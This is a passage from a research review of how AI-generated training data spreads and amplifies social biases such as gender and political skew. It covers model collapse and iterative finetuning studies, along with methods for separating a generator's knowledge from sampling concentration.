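A model's predictions may later become training data for another model. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that how much bias then grows depends closely on whether the model's outputs behave like random samples from the data it learned from. They don't if the model always chooses the most likely answer.

Counting biases in the data can also miss one that a model picks up, such as the preference for cats hidden in lists of numbers. Or it can find one that has no consistent effect on the model, such as the word overlap in Zhang and Pavlick's generated pairs. Researchers therefore need to test the trained model and compare it with one trained on the same amount of human data.

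### Human biographies mixed with generated ones

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "bias inheritance" to mean bias that passes from generated data to the model trained on them. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,600 short biographies to recognise six professions, including nurse, architect and professor. In the control condition, people had written all the biographies, half of them about men and half about women. In the other conditions, Llama had written 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. The researchers tested every model on 1,800 human-written biographies, again half about each gender.

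Adding generated biographies raised accuracy on men and lowered it on women, whatever their share of the data. The tuned models recommended higher salaries than before for both men and women, but with nearly every kind of generated biography, the increase was larger for men.

Most of these biographies came from prompts designed to introduce bias, though none asked for a stereotype outright. Some prompts specified a gender, an age or a culture, and others gave only a name that suggested them. The rest described two people in the same workplace and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". Biographies from these comparisons lowered accuracy on women more than those from prompts about one person. These results show the effect of deliberately biased prompts, and ordinary generated data may have a smaller effect.

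A neutral prompt is closer to ordinary use than a deliberately biased one. When Llama was prompted for 100-word biographies of people in a given profession, such as nursing, with no mention of gender, it wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architect, including software engineering. Each tuned model then had to choose one of eight equally qualified candidates in a hiring test. The candidates were a man and a woman with names from each of four cultures. Models tuned on the biographies from the neutral prompt showed larger disparities between candidates than models tuned on any of the deliberately biased biographies.

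Li and colleagues also repeated the training for several rounds, each time combining human biographies with an equal number of neutral generated ones. Accuracy fell for both men and women. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, even though the generated text was mostly about women. Closing or reversing a representation gap in the data evidently doesn't guarantee better results for the underrepresented group.

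Small amounts of generated data sometimes helped. In a separate experiment, Llama answered survey questions in the role of someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, and the researchers mixed these answers with real people's. When 10% or 20% of the answers were generated, models tuned on the mix generally became better at detecting spam and offensive language in texts from those cultures. But they became worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, and worse still when the share of generated answers was larger.

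The direction of the bias also depended on the model. When Li and colleagues tuned GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, it recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and chose women more often in the hiring test. The researchers suggest that post-training had made GPT-4o-mini favour historically under-represented groups, which would fit the excess of women in many models' stories. But each model learned from its own output, so we can't tell whether the text or the model caused the difference.

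The researchers tried three remedies for the Llama models. They put a warning about possible bias in front of each generated text, replaced words for groups with a blank, or penalized differences between human and generated texts, measured as the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two sets. Each remedy helped with some tasks and amounts of generated data but not others. Blanking out words, for example, worked best when only 5% of the data were generated.

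### Training on a model's own output, round after round

Model collapse is the loss of rare cases, and then of quality, when models train repeatedly on model output. Chance alone can start it. If 1% of a model's texts concern some group, a sample of 100 texts has a 37% probability (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none about that group. A new model trained only on such a sample could never write about the group. On average, chance leaves the group's share at 1%, but once the share reaches zero it can't recover. A pretrained model is less vulnerable because it also retains what it learned from other text.

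Chance therefore explains why rare groups vanish, but not why a stereotype would keep growing in one direction. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether stereotypes grow this way. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write replacement biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

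The researchers generated the biographies in two ways. In one, the model received the first 30 tokens of each human-written biography and wrote the rest, so people had written almost half of the final text. In the other, it received three human-written biographies as examples and wrote a new one. The researchers also compared two training schedules. In the first, they continued training the model from the previous round. In the second, they started each round from the same earlier version of the model, so only the data passed from one round to the next.

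The test was to read a human-written biography and choose between the person's real profession and one fixed alternative, such as attorney or paralegal. The researchers measured the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between men and women in how often the model recognised the correct profession. If *M*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ are the percentages of men and women in profession *i* whom the model classifies correctly, the overall gap is

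gap = √[ (1/28) × Σᵢ (*M*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ)² ].

Squaring stops gaps in men's favour from cancelling gaps in women's favour, and it gives extra weight to the professions with the largest gaps. The table's last column shows the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and medicine. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Further training | Gap at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Exam score after round 4 |
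|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, no restarts | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |
| Completed openings, no restarts | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 33.8% |
| Written from examples, no restarts | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 26.9% |
| Completed openings, with restarts | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.3% |
| Written from examples, with restarts | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 39.4% |

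All 20 gaps after training on generated data were larger than any gap in the human-only control. This is good evidence that the generated biographies made the small model treat men and women less equally than the human ones did. The human biographies also widened the gap, which was only 10.3 before the model trained on any biographies.

Two professions, attorneys and nurses, account for about two thirds of the net rise in squared gaps in the run with completed openings and no restarts. By round five, the model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female attorneys, up from 21 at the start. It therefore misclassified far more of the women as paralegals, the only other option. For nurses, the gap in women's favour grew from 9 points to 43. Both changes follow familiar stereotypes, but the gaps for other professions changed erratically. In the run with completed openings and restarts,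 the gap for people who work as models went from 46 points in men's favour to 12 in women's in a single round. Proskurina and colleagues report only one run of each kind, so the differences between rounds may be partly noise.

Other measures of bias changed less consistently. In the run where the gap grew most, a score for how strongly gender affects the probability of stereotyped statements rose from 0.51 to 1.02. But the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The researchers did not report either measure for the human-only control, so further training on human data might have had similar effects. A third measure, the difference between the probabilities the model gives to biographies of women and of men, grew almost as much with human data as with generated data.

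### Does bias come before collapse?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before the usual signs of model collapse appear, which would make bias an early warning. The first-round results support this. With completed openings and restarts, the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 while the exam score stayed at 42%. After five rounds, the score was still 39% and the gap was 17.9, so a developer who measured only general ability would have missed most of the change.

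The later rounds without restarts are weaker evidence. After four more rounds of human biographies, the exam score fell from 42.1% to 34.6%, almost as far as it did with completed openings. The model was probably forgetting other subjects because it was reading only biographies, an effect that has little to do with who wrote them. The largest increase in the gap, from 15.9 to 20.4, also came after most of that decline.

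When the model wrote biographies from examples and never restarted, the gap between men and women grew for two rounds and then shrank to 13.5, close to where it began. By then the model's exam score was 24.6%, no better than guessing, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. The gap can shrink because a model is losing the ability to tell professions apart, so a falling gap late in the process is not evidence that the model has recovered.

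The researchers also base an argument on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. With completed openings and no restarts, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap grew. But the researchers measured it on the texts the model had just trained on, and it also fell with human data, to 12.0. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity kept falling as its articles became repetitive and incoherent, because repetition is easy to predict. Low perplexity on a model's own kind of text is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't deteriorated.

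### Traits that fade, persist or grow

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that repeated rounds of training on generated data usually didn't strengthen the traits they tested. ("Idempotent" describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.) They first trained models to show one of seven traits: a mystical tone, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humans, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or a habit of giving harmful financial advice. They then trained each new model on the previous one's output, restarting from the original model every time. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100 in answers to 12 questions.

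The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. When models learned from free-form documents, this happened in 12 of 270 runs, about 4%. In the other runs, the trait mostly persisted or faded. Training on answers to users' questions gave similar results. Amplification depended on tiny details. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the initial training set had 24 examples but nearly disappeared when it had 26.

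Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random choices made during training and sampling. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they also retrained the first model, the trait grew in only one of 170. Models in which a trait had grown often became incoherent too, including one that answered questions about luck almost entirely in emojis.

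Preference training was the exception. It shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and they kept training the latest model instead of restarting. The mystical tone and superstitious optimism grew reliably, contempt for humans grew moderately, and harmful advice grew very little. The answers stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter.

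A simplified example shows why it matters whether each round of preference training restarts from the original model. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user (odds of 1 to 4) and that each round doubles the odds. If training continues from the latest model, the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% over four rounds. If every round restarts and has the same effect, the share is 33% each time. When the researchers restarted every round, amplification mostly disappeared.

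They assumed that users always prefer the newest model's answers, which is an extreme case. But raters may consistently reward some qualities, as with the preference for typical text described earlier. A company that keeps updating the same model on such ratings could strengthen a bias even if each update is small.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Proskurina and colleagues report growing bias, and Roe and colleagues report that most traits persist or fade, but their results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. With completed openings and restarts, the equal-opportunity gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and was about the same, 17.9, in round five. That looks like a single increase that persisted rather than bias that compounded. With biographies written from examples, the gap rose from 16.4 to 18.9, which looks more like growth, but one run can't establish a trend.

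The traits also had different origins. Roe and colleagues added theirs by training, and most were weak or absent in the original model. After a restart, such a trait could return only through the generated data, and it might be lost if the data reproduced it imperfectly. Qwen2.5-0.5B already associated professions with genders before the experiment began, so restarting didn't remove those associations, and the generated biographies only had to strengthen them.

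The measures also differ in sensitivity. When a model has to choose between two professions, a slight change in probability can change its answer. If its probability that a woman is an attorney falls from 52% to 48%, it will call her a paralegal instead, although any text it writes about her might look much the same. Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold is on a different scale that can't be compared with these probabilities, but a small shift in tone would fall below it. Some traits that "persisted" in their study could therefore have become slightly stronger.

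Restarts can't explain the whole difference. Roe and colleagues also trained a model on its own documents without restarting and found no amplification. Of Proskurina and colleagues' two runs without restarts, one ended with a much larger gap and the other ended with a gap close to the original. Continuing from the latest model seems riskiest when training also rewards the model for moving away from where it started. Model size may also matter, since Roe and colleagues used models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and Proskurina and colleagues used one with half a billion.

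### Bias without collapse, and collapse without bias

Wang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 separates bias from collapse more clearly. They trained GPT-2 on the balanced human-written articles, used it to generate 1,518 new ones, trained the next version on those, and repeated this for ten generations. The share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6% in generation six, then levelled off. One human-written article discussed the electoral dilemmas behind Donald Trump's immigration policy. By the fourth generation, GPT-2's version mostly praised Trump's personal qualities.

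GPT-2 always generated the most probable next token in this experiment, so random sampling during generation can't explain the result. Always picking the most probable token is an extreme form of sharpening, so developers who sample at an ordinary temperature might see less amplification. GPT-2 is also far too old for its results to predict what current models would do.

The researchers then repeated the process, starting with only centrist articles and putting a random 10% of the human articles back into the training data in every generation. The text stayed coherent, but the share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. A remedy for collapse therefore does not necessarily stop a model from becoming more one-sided. In the first version of the study, from October 2024, Wang and colleagues had written that such remedies were effective against both problems.

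Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-2 by comparing 9,216 of its neurons, the small units whose outputs the model combines, across 66 trained versions of the model. Changes in the weights of 3,243 neurons were significantly related to changes in political bias, and changes in the weights of 1,033 were related to changes in text quality. Only 389 neurons were in both groups. The researchers conclude that largely distinct sets of neurons drive bias amplification and collapse.

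The overlap is about what chance would produce. If being linked to bias and being linked to quality were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both groups (3,243 × 1,033 / 9,216). This fits the idea that bias and collapse have separate causes, but it doesn't show that these neurons produce either one. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, about 460 of the 9,216 neurons would pass each test by chance, which could be nearly half of the 1,033 linked to quality. When the researchers used the neurons' activity instead of their weights, 3,062 were related to bias and only two to quality. The drop from 1,033 to two makes the method look unstable. A stronger test would change the neurons linked to bias and check whether the bias changes while quality stays the same.

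Collapse can also occur without shrinking any group's share. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image generators, each on the previous one's pictures. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the minority group's share fell to 0%. On FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender, the pictures deteriorated badly but the groups stayed balanced. Because these results come from images rather than text, they show only that the effect of collapse on groups can vary.

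Wyllie and colleagues also trained chains of classifiers, each on labels from the one before. A new classifier was nearly 100% accurate and showed no unfairness on one standard measure when tested against the previous classifier's labels, but both accuracy and fairness had declined when tested against the original labels. If developers use generated data for testing as well as training, a model may appear fair only because the test data has shifted in the same way as the model.

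To counteract this drift, the researchers selected each batch of training examples so that every combination of group and label had a more equal share. This made the classifiers fairer on most of the datasets. It failed on FairFace because the first generator produced too few adequate pictures of people of most races to select from.

### What mixing in human data changes

Human data can stop bias from growing indefinitely, but only by pulling the model towards whatever the human data contain. A simple model shows how. Let *H* be the level of bias in the human data, *h* their share of each round's training data, and *d* the amount of bias that each round of training adds. If the rest of the data has the current model's bias, then

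next bias = *h* × *H* + (1 − *h*) × current bias + *d*.

The bias stops changing when it reaches *H* + *d*/*h*, where *H* is the bias of the human data, *d* is the bias each round adds, and *h* is the human share of the data. If each round adds 1 percentage point, a human share of 10% holds the bias at 10 points above the human data's level, and a share of 50% holds it at 2 points above. With no human data, the bias keeps growing until something else stops it. In real models, *d* may change from round to round.

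Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they put 10% of the balanced human articles back into each generation, 41.9% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning after ten generations, compared with a peak of about two thirds without any human articles. That is still higher than the one third among the human articles, but lower than GPT-2's 46.8% before any of this training. When they kept all the earlier datasets, human and generated, the share was 42.7%, even though human articles made up only one eleventh of that collection by the last generation.

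With the centrist articles, the same remedy had the opposite effect. All the human articles came from centrist outlets, so when the centrist share of GPT-2's output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, the model moved closer to its human data. Wang and colleagues call this bias amplification because their standard is an even political balance, but measured against the human dataset, the model became less biased.

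Human data may change in response to models. In some experiments, Wyllie and colleagues used equal parts human and generated data, and assumed that people from groups the model served badly would stop contributing. The human half slowed collapse considerably, but the data became less representative as these people left. A fixed archive of older human data would avoid this, though the archive's own gaps would remain.

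Studies of how much human data a model needs usually measure accuracy instead of bias. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained Llama3-8B to check claims and answer questions about given texts, gradually replacing the human examples in eight datasets with ones from GPT-3.5. On most of the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the examples lowered scores only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered them considerably. Putting just 125 human examples back into a training set of 5,000 reliably improved the scores.

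Models trained only on generated claim-checking examples did worse even though those examples contained fewer duplicates than the human ones, so a lack of variety doesn't seem to explain the difference. Shared artifacts in the human training and test examples don't fully explain it either, because accuracy also fell when the researchers trained models on some of the claim-checking datasets and tested them on another.

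Ashok and May did not check whether the 125 human examples changed how the models treated different groups. The examples might not have, since a few typical ones could teach a model the format and difficulty of a task without mentioning any rare group. If 1% of human examples concern a particular group, a random set of 125 will contain about one on average and has a 28% chance of containing none. To reduce a social bias, a developer might need to choose human examples based on which groups they cover.

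On WANLI, one of the eight datasets, adding 200 "human" examples improved accuracy as much as adding roughly 17,000 generated ones. But GPT-3 had written most of WANLI's text, so human prose can't explain why those 200 examples helped so much. The human labels, the filtering or simply the similarity to the test examples may have mattered more.

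## Why the two effects are hard to separate, and how it could be done

Comparing a human dataset with a generated one shows only the sum of the knowledge effect and concentration. If one effect increases bias and the other reduces it, both can be large even when the difference between the datasets is small.

In this invented example, women are 18% of the engineers in a set of stories that people wrote. A generator that has learned more about the world would make 35% of its engineers women if its output weren't concentrated on the more likely choices. The developer samples at *T* = 0.5, which does concentrate it. For simplicity, this acts directly on the choice of gender, so women's share falls to 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.65²) = 22.5%. Comparing the two sets of stories shows only the net increase of 4.5 points, and not the 17 points that knowledge added or the 12.5 that concentration removed.

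The full calculation needs a fourth number, the share of women after the same sharpening of the human stories.

| Women's share of engineers | Not sharpened | Sharpened at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 18% | 4.6% |
| Generator | 35% | 22.5% |

The size of each effect depends slightly on which one we apply first. If we sharpen the human stories and then switch to the generator, concentration removes 13.4 points and knowledge adds 17.9. Neither order is more correct, so a fair summary is the average of the two orders, about +17 points for knowledge and −13 for concentration. The order matters much more if we measure in odds. Switching to the generator multiplies the ratio of women to men by about 2.5 before sharpening and by 6 after it.

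Separating the effects helps show whether a comparison would still hold with a different amount of sharpening. Suppose the reference standard is a workforce in which 25% of engineers are women. The human stories understate women's share by 7 points and the generated ones by only 2.5, so the generated stories are less biased. But the unsharpened generator overstates the share by 10 points, and its output comes close to the standard only because sharpening happens to lower the share by 12.5 points. At *T* = 0.3, women's share would be 11%, and the generated stories would be more biased than the human ones.

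Measuring diversity doesn't separate the two effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures it as the probability that two independent outputs are the same. In the example, two random engineers have the same gender 70% of the time in the human stories and 65% of the time in the generated ones. The generated stories look more diverse than the human ones, even though sharpening made them less diverse by raising the probability from 55% to 65%.

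The same paper gives an exact formula for such differences. If *p* is the target's share for each option and *b* is the model's average error on that option, the expected difference in this probability is

variance between training runs + Σ *b*² + 2 Σ *pb*.

With a single fixed generator, the variance term is zero and the other two are +0.4 and −5.7 points, which gives the difference of about 5 points. But *b* is the 4.5-point change we started with, so we can't use the formula to tell how much of it came from knowledge and how much from sharpening.

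### What else changes between the datasets

Human and generated datasets usually differ in several other ways, and each can look like one of the two effects.

| Difference | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A request for balance can look like knowledge |
| Seed examples | Human examples in the prompt can supply variety, or a skew |
| Post-training | Raters' preferences can change a group's share without any new facts |
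| Label errors | Random errors weaken every link between a group and a label |
| Size | A larger dataset contains more rare cases |
| Text quality | Nonsense can raise a diversity score |
| Memorisation | A generator that has seen the human dataset may partly copy it |
| Judge model | A judge with the generator's biases may not detect them |

Label errors are easy to overlook because they can make data look fairer. If 70% of men and 50% of women in a dataset are labelled "recommended", and a generator then gets a random 10% of the labels wrong, the figures become 66% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but only because the labels are less accurate.

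Changing the prompt to balance the groups can also change the stories. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had models write about people in 60 occupations. When the prompt specified the main character's gender, the share of stories that remarked on that gender as unusual rose from under 0.5% to about 3%. A classifier could also tell these stories from the usual ones more easily than it could when the researchers set only the first pronoun. A balanced prompt may therefore add a stereotype even if it fixes a gap in representation.

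Copying is only partly detectable. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* removed generated texts that closely resembled each other or the human examples. This filtering can't detect a generator that has learned only a benchmark's style, as GPT-4 may have done with SNLI. Removing near-duplicates also makes the generated data less concentrated than what the model wrote.

Researchers often use judge models to count people in thousands of stories, but Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of ways to evaluate generated data, warn that scoring and filtering with language models introduces biases specific to those models. Researchers can check a judge on stories where the character's gender is already known. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested theirs on 9,600 stories whose prompts stated the character's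 gender. It gave the stated gender for 90.5% of them, the other gender for 5.5% and none for 4%. An error rate of 5.5% is tolerable when measuring a 17-point effect but not a 4.5-point one, especially if the errors are more common for women than for men.

A judge may also favour text from certain sources. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that fine-tuning reduced models' preference for their own output when they act as judges, most when the training data were human and least when they came from a single generator. The choice of judge could therefore affect the result when a judge trained on generated data is used to compare generated with human text.

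### Comparing what a model can describe with what it writes

One way to isolate concentration is to compare a model's answers with the probabilities that the same model reports. Both come from the same weights, so any difference must come from how the model turns what it has learned into individual answers.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, did this with 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys of Americans. For each question, they had GPT-4o answer once in the role of each of 100 people. They also asked it to estimate directly the percentage of people who would choose each option. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares, so 0 means the sets are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

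GPT-4o's role-played answers were 0.46 away from the real survey results, and its direct estimates were 0.22 away. The answers and the estimates must therefore be at least 0.24 apart. This means the gap between what GPT-4o could describe and what it produced was at least as large as the error in its description.

Bad role descriptions don't explain the gap. When Jang and colleagues copied real respondents' demographic details into the role descriptions, the error was 0.48, no better than before. Poor estimates on certain questions don't explain it either. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst, their error was still only 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the role-played answers.

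But estimating percentages is a different task from answering as one person. GPT-4o's training data may include reports of these surveys, and the model could reproduce a published percentage without using it when prompted to answer as a 45-year-old from Ohio. The comparison also treats the survey results as the standard and includes no biased human dataset, so it can't show whether the model's knowledge would improve on a poor human sample.

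Jang and colleagues ran a simpler test that states the right proportions in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to know anything about the world. They told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and sent the request 200 times. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B. The whole error is therefore concentration. A researcher could do the same with stories by stating in each request that 35% of engineers are women, then counting how many of the engineers in the stories are women. If the share were still only 22%, a lack of knowledge could not be the reason.

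### A near-complete separation for gender

Che and colleagues come closest to separating the effects for a social bias. They studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in a few at a time, in any order rather than left to right. A single calculation on the blank row gives the model's probability that a story's first gendered pronoun will be female, which the researchers call the model's belief. To check it, they sampled 120 stories for each of 60 prompts with a slow method that adds no bias of its own. The two measures ranked the occupations almost identically.

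LLaDA, one of the models, gave a probability of 66% that a manager would be a woman, but only 21% of the managers in the stories it generated with default settings were women. The model and the prompts were the same, so the sampling method caused the difference.

Sharpening alone can't explain the drop, because it would have raised the 66%. The researchers found two causes. LLaDA proposes a word for every blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities, so it tends to discard an unlikely pronoun. It also fills in the most probable words first, and these tend to make the story sound as if it is about a man before any pronoun appears. In occupations where the model's probability of a woman was near 50%, the default method produced a share of women about 14 percentage points below half, while filling in the blanks in random order caused no such shift.

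Across all 60 occupations, the default method multiplied the log-odds of a woman by about 1.8, which is roughly what sharpening at *T* = 0.56 would do. Here the researchers could measure the amplification directly instead of inferring it from a lack of variety.

The result may not carry over to ordinary language models, which write from left to right. Che and colleagues also tested one of these, Qwen2.5-7B. Women were 78.6% of its characters at a sampling temperature of 1 and 81.7% when it always picked the most likely word. Sampling settings hardly affected its overall gender balance, though post-training could already have concentrated the probabilities it sampled from. The study also has no human-written stories, so it shows how much bias the sampler adds to the model's probabilities, but not whether those probabilities are less biased than what people write.

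### Making one generator more or less varied

Researchers can also vary the temperature while keeping the generator and prompt fixed. If a bias grows steadily as the temperature falls, concentration is a likely cause. A bias that stays the same at every temperature more likely comes from the model's probabilities.

This works best at temperatures below 1, because higher ones add errors as well as variety. As Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, only a few of the many thousands of possible tokens are acceptable at most points in a sentence, and raising the temperature moves probability to all the others. In a hypothetical case where ten acceptable tokens share 99% of the probability equally and 99,990 unacceptable ones share the remaining 1% equally, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of drawing an unacceptable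 token from 1% to about 50%.

Raising the temperature can make a model's output more random without making it cover more of what people write. *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study of flattened survey answers, found that GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4. At that temperature it used more distinct phrases than people did, but its answers were still less diverse on the other three measures. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that simulated survey answers matched real populations better at higher temperatures, but more of the responses were invalid.

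Filtering out bad text afterwards could undo some of the added variety, so an analysis should report how many texts about each group the filter removed at each temperature.

Some loss of diversity comes from making fewer errors. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the variety among all of a model's answers with the variety among its correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity after post-training remained when they counted only correct answers. On maths tests the figure was 57% to 64%, and on one programming test it was less than 10%. A study of bias needs a similar check, because a generator that stops writing nonsensical stories about women engineers has become less varied but not more biased. But stories have no answer key, so someone would have to decide which ones are acceptable.

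### Before and after post-training

Some developers release a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can compare versions that learned from the same pretraining data. Gadhia and colleagues made this comparison with OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They asked four versions for stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the person's gender.

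Every stage of post-training increased the odds that the character was a woman. By the last stage, the odds were 3.1 times as high as in the base model, which would raise a share of 50% to 76%. The training examples don't obviously explain this. In the data for the first stage, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the chosen occupations referred to men. The ranking of occupations changed less than the overall share. Carpenters and mechanics, for example, remained the least likely to be women. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a similar pattern for expertise. Tuning generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers but didn't substantially change how demographic groups ranked.

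These comparisons isolate the effect of post-training, but not of concentration, because post-training can also change which groups the model favours. Gadhia and colleagues also had to use different prompts, because a base model only continues text. They gave the base model the opening of a first-person story and instructed the tuned versions to write a story of up to 300 words.

That may be why they found that post-training generally made the stories more diverse in meaning, while Karouzos and colleagues found a large drop in the same model family. In the Karouzos study, the average difference in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 after post-training. The tasks and the embeddings also differed between the studies, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. But researchers can't assume that the base model is always more varied.

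Jang and colleagues avoided the problem of different prompts by changing the weights gradually. They took the difference between a base model's weights and a tuned model's, and added 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or 125% of it to the base model. They used the same prompt each time, which stated the target proportions. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.20 at 0% to 0.46 at 100% and 0.52 at 125%.

They also compared the Qwen2.5 base model with a version that had trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning. The error was 0.20 for the base model, 0.17 for the version with more training, and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. Learning more therefore doesn't have to make a model's output more concentrated. But code probably doesn't teach a model much about engineers' genders. The effect of knowledge alone could be tested by continuing the pretraining of one copy of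 a model on census reports and another on unrelated text, then comparing the stories they write.

### Matching the datasets

A researcher could also make the two datasets equal in one respect and see what difference remains. In the engineering example, weighting each generated story about a woman by 0.8 and each one about a man by 1.06 would make women count for 18% of both datasets. If the generated stories still called women "warm" less often, the share of women couldn't be the reason.

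But this adjustment also removes any improvement in women's share, which may be the main benefit of the generator's knowledge. It only works for characteristics that someone has listed, and it can't restore a group that the generator never wrote about. If only three stories are about deaf engineers, giving them more weight repeats the same three people.

Fine-tuning the generator until its diversity matches people's has a similar drawback. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, three of four models initially gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 human examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate. But the models did this by learning how often people give each answer, so if the human sample were skewed, they would learn the skew too, and the knowledge effect would disappear along with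 the concentration.

Researchers could instead compare generators that have learned different things, adjusting each one's temperature until their outputs are equally diverse. The result would depend on the diversity measure, since two sets of stories can have equally varied wording but different shares of female characters. The generators would probably also differ in size, text quality and post-training. Two copies of one model with different additional pretraining would make a better comparison than models from two companies, because they would differ less in these other ways.

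### Controls for training experiments

When a study measures how a trained model behaves, it can include a control trained only on human data, as in the repeated training on biographies. Comparing the two can show that generated data had a different effect from human data, but not whether knowledge or concentration caused the difference.

Zhang and Pavlick used a deliberately biased control in which overlap perfectly predicted entailment. Such a control shows only whether the test can detect a bias that strong. Researchers could learn more from a series of datasets in which overlap predicts entailment, for example, 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. They could then estimate which of these datasets the ordinary generated data most resemble, and how small an effect the experiment can detect.

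The trained model must also lack some of the generator's knowledge. Zhang and Pavlick's generator and classifier both started as Llama-2-7B, so the generator had no broad knowledge that the classifier lacked. Their experiment could show that concentration made the classifier worse, but it was unlikely to show that knowledge made it better. An experiment on the knowledge effect should train a model from scratch or start with one that has much less knowledge than the generator.

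### What each study can isolate

No published study seems to have filled in all four cells of the table at the start of this section with real data on a social bias. Each of the main studies isolates part of the problem.

| Study | What it can isolate | What remains mixed or unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Proebsting and Poliak | The total difference in artifacts under nearly the same instructions | Knowledge, concentration and post-training |
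| Liu and colleagues (WANLI) | Part of the benefit of difficult examples | GPT-3's knowledge, the seed examples, the filter and the human labels |
| Zhang and Pavlick | The effect of generated instead of human training data on one shortcut | Knowledge and concentration |
| Seedat and colleagues | The use of knowledge that depends on column names | How much concentration reduced the benefit |
| Proskurina and colleagues | The effect of generated instead of human biographies on a small model | Knowledge and concentration |
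| Wang and colleagues (GPT-2) | Some growth in bias without a loss of coherence | The model's existing tendency and the choice of the likeliest word |
| Jang and colleagues | Concentration, when the prompt states the target | Whether knowledge improves on a biased human dataset |
| Che and colleagues | What the sampling method adds to a model's gender bias | Whether the model's belief is less biased than human stories |
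| Gadhia and colleagues | Changes between stages of post-training | The effect of different prompts for the base model |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Fewer errors as opposed to less variety among correct answers | Which groups or opinions disappear |

### An experiment with all four cells

A full test could start with stories by people who worked without AI. The stories would be written after the generator's training data ended, so that it can't have memorised them. The generator would get the same instructions as the people and no human examples. Researchers would then draw equal-sized sets for each of the four cells, and people who don't know each story's source would record each character's gender and how the story portrays them.

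The two effects can be easier to detect separately than combined. To have an 80% chance of detecting the combined difference, 18% versus 22.5%, at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,250 stories in each set. They would need only about 100 per set to detect the 17-point knowledge effect, and about 200 to detect the 12.5-point loss from sharpening. A small study could therefore find no difference between human and generated stories despite having enough data to detect each effect separately.

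The hardest condition to create is sharpened human data. Researchers can resample the human stories so that women's share falls to 4.6%, but real sharpening affects every word, not only gender. They could instead train a language model on the human stories and sample from it at a low temperature, but a pretrained model would bring in outside knowledge. A model trained from scratch would avoid this but would need far more stories than a typical human dataset contains.

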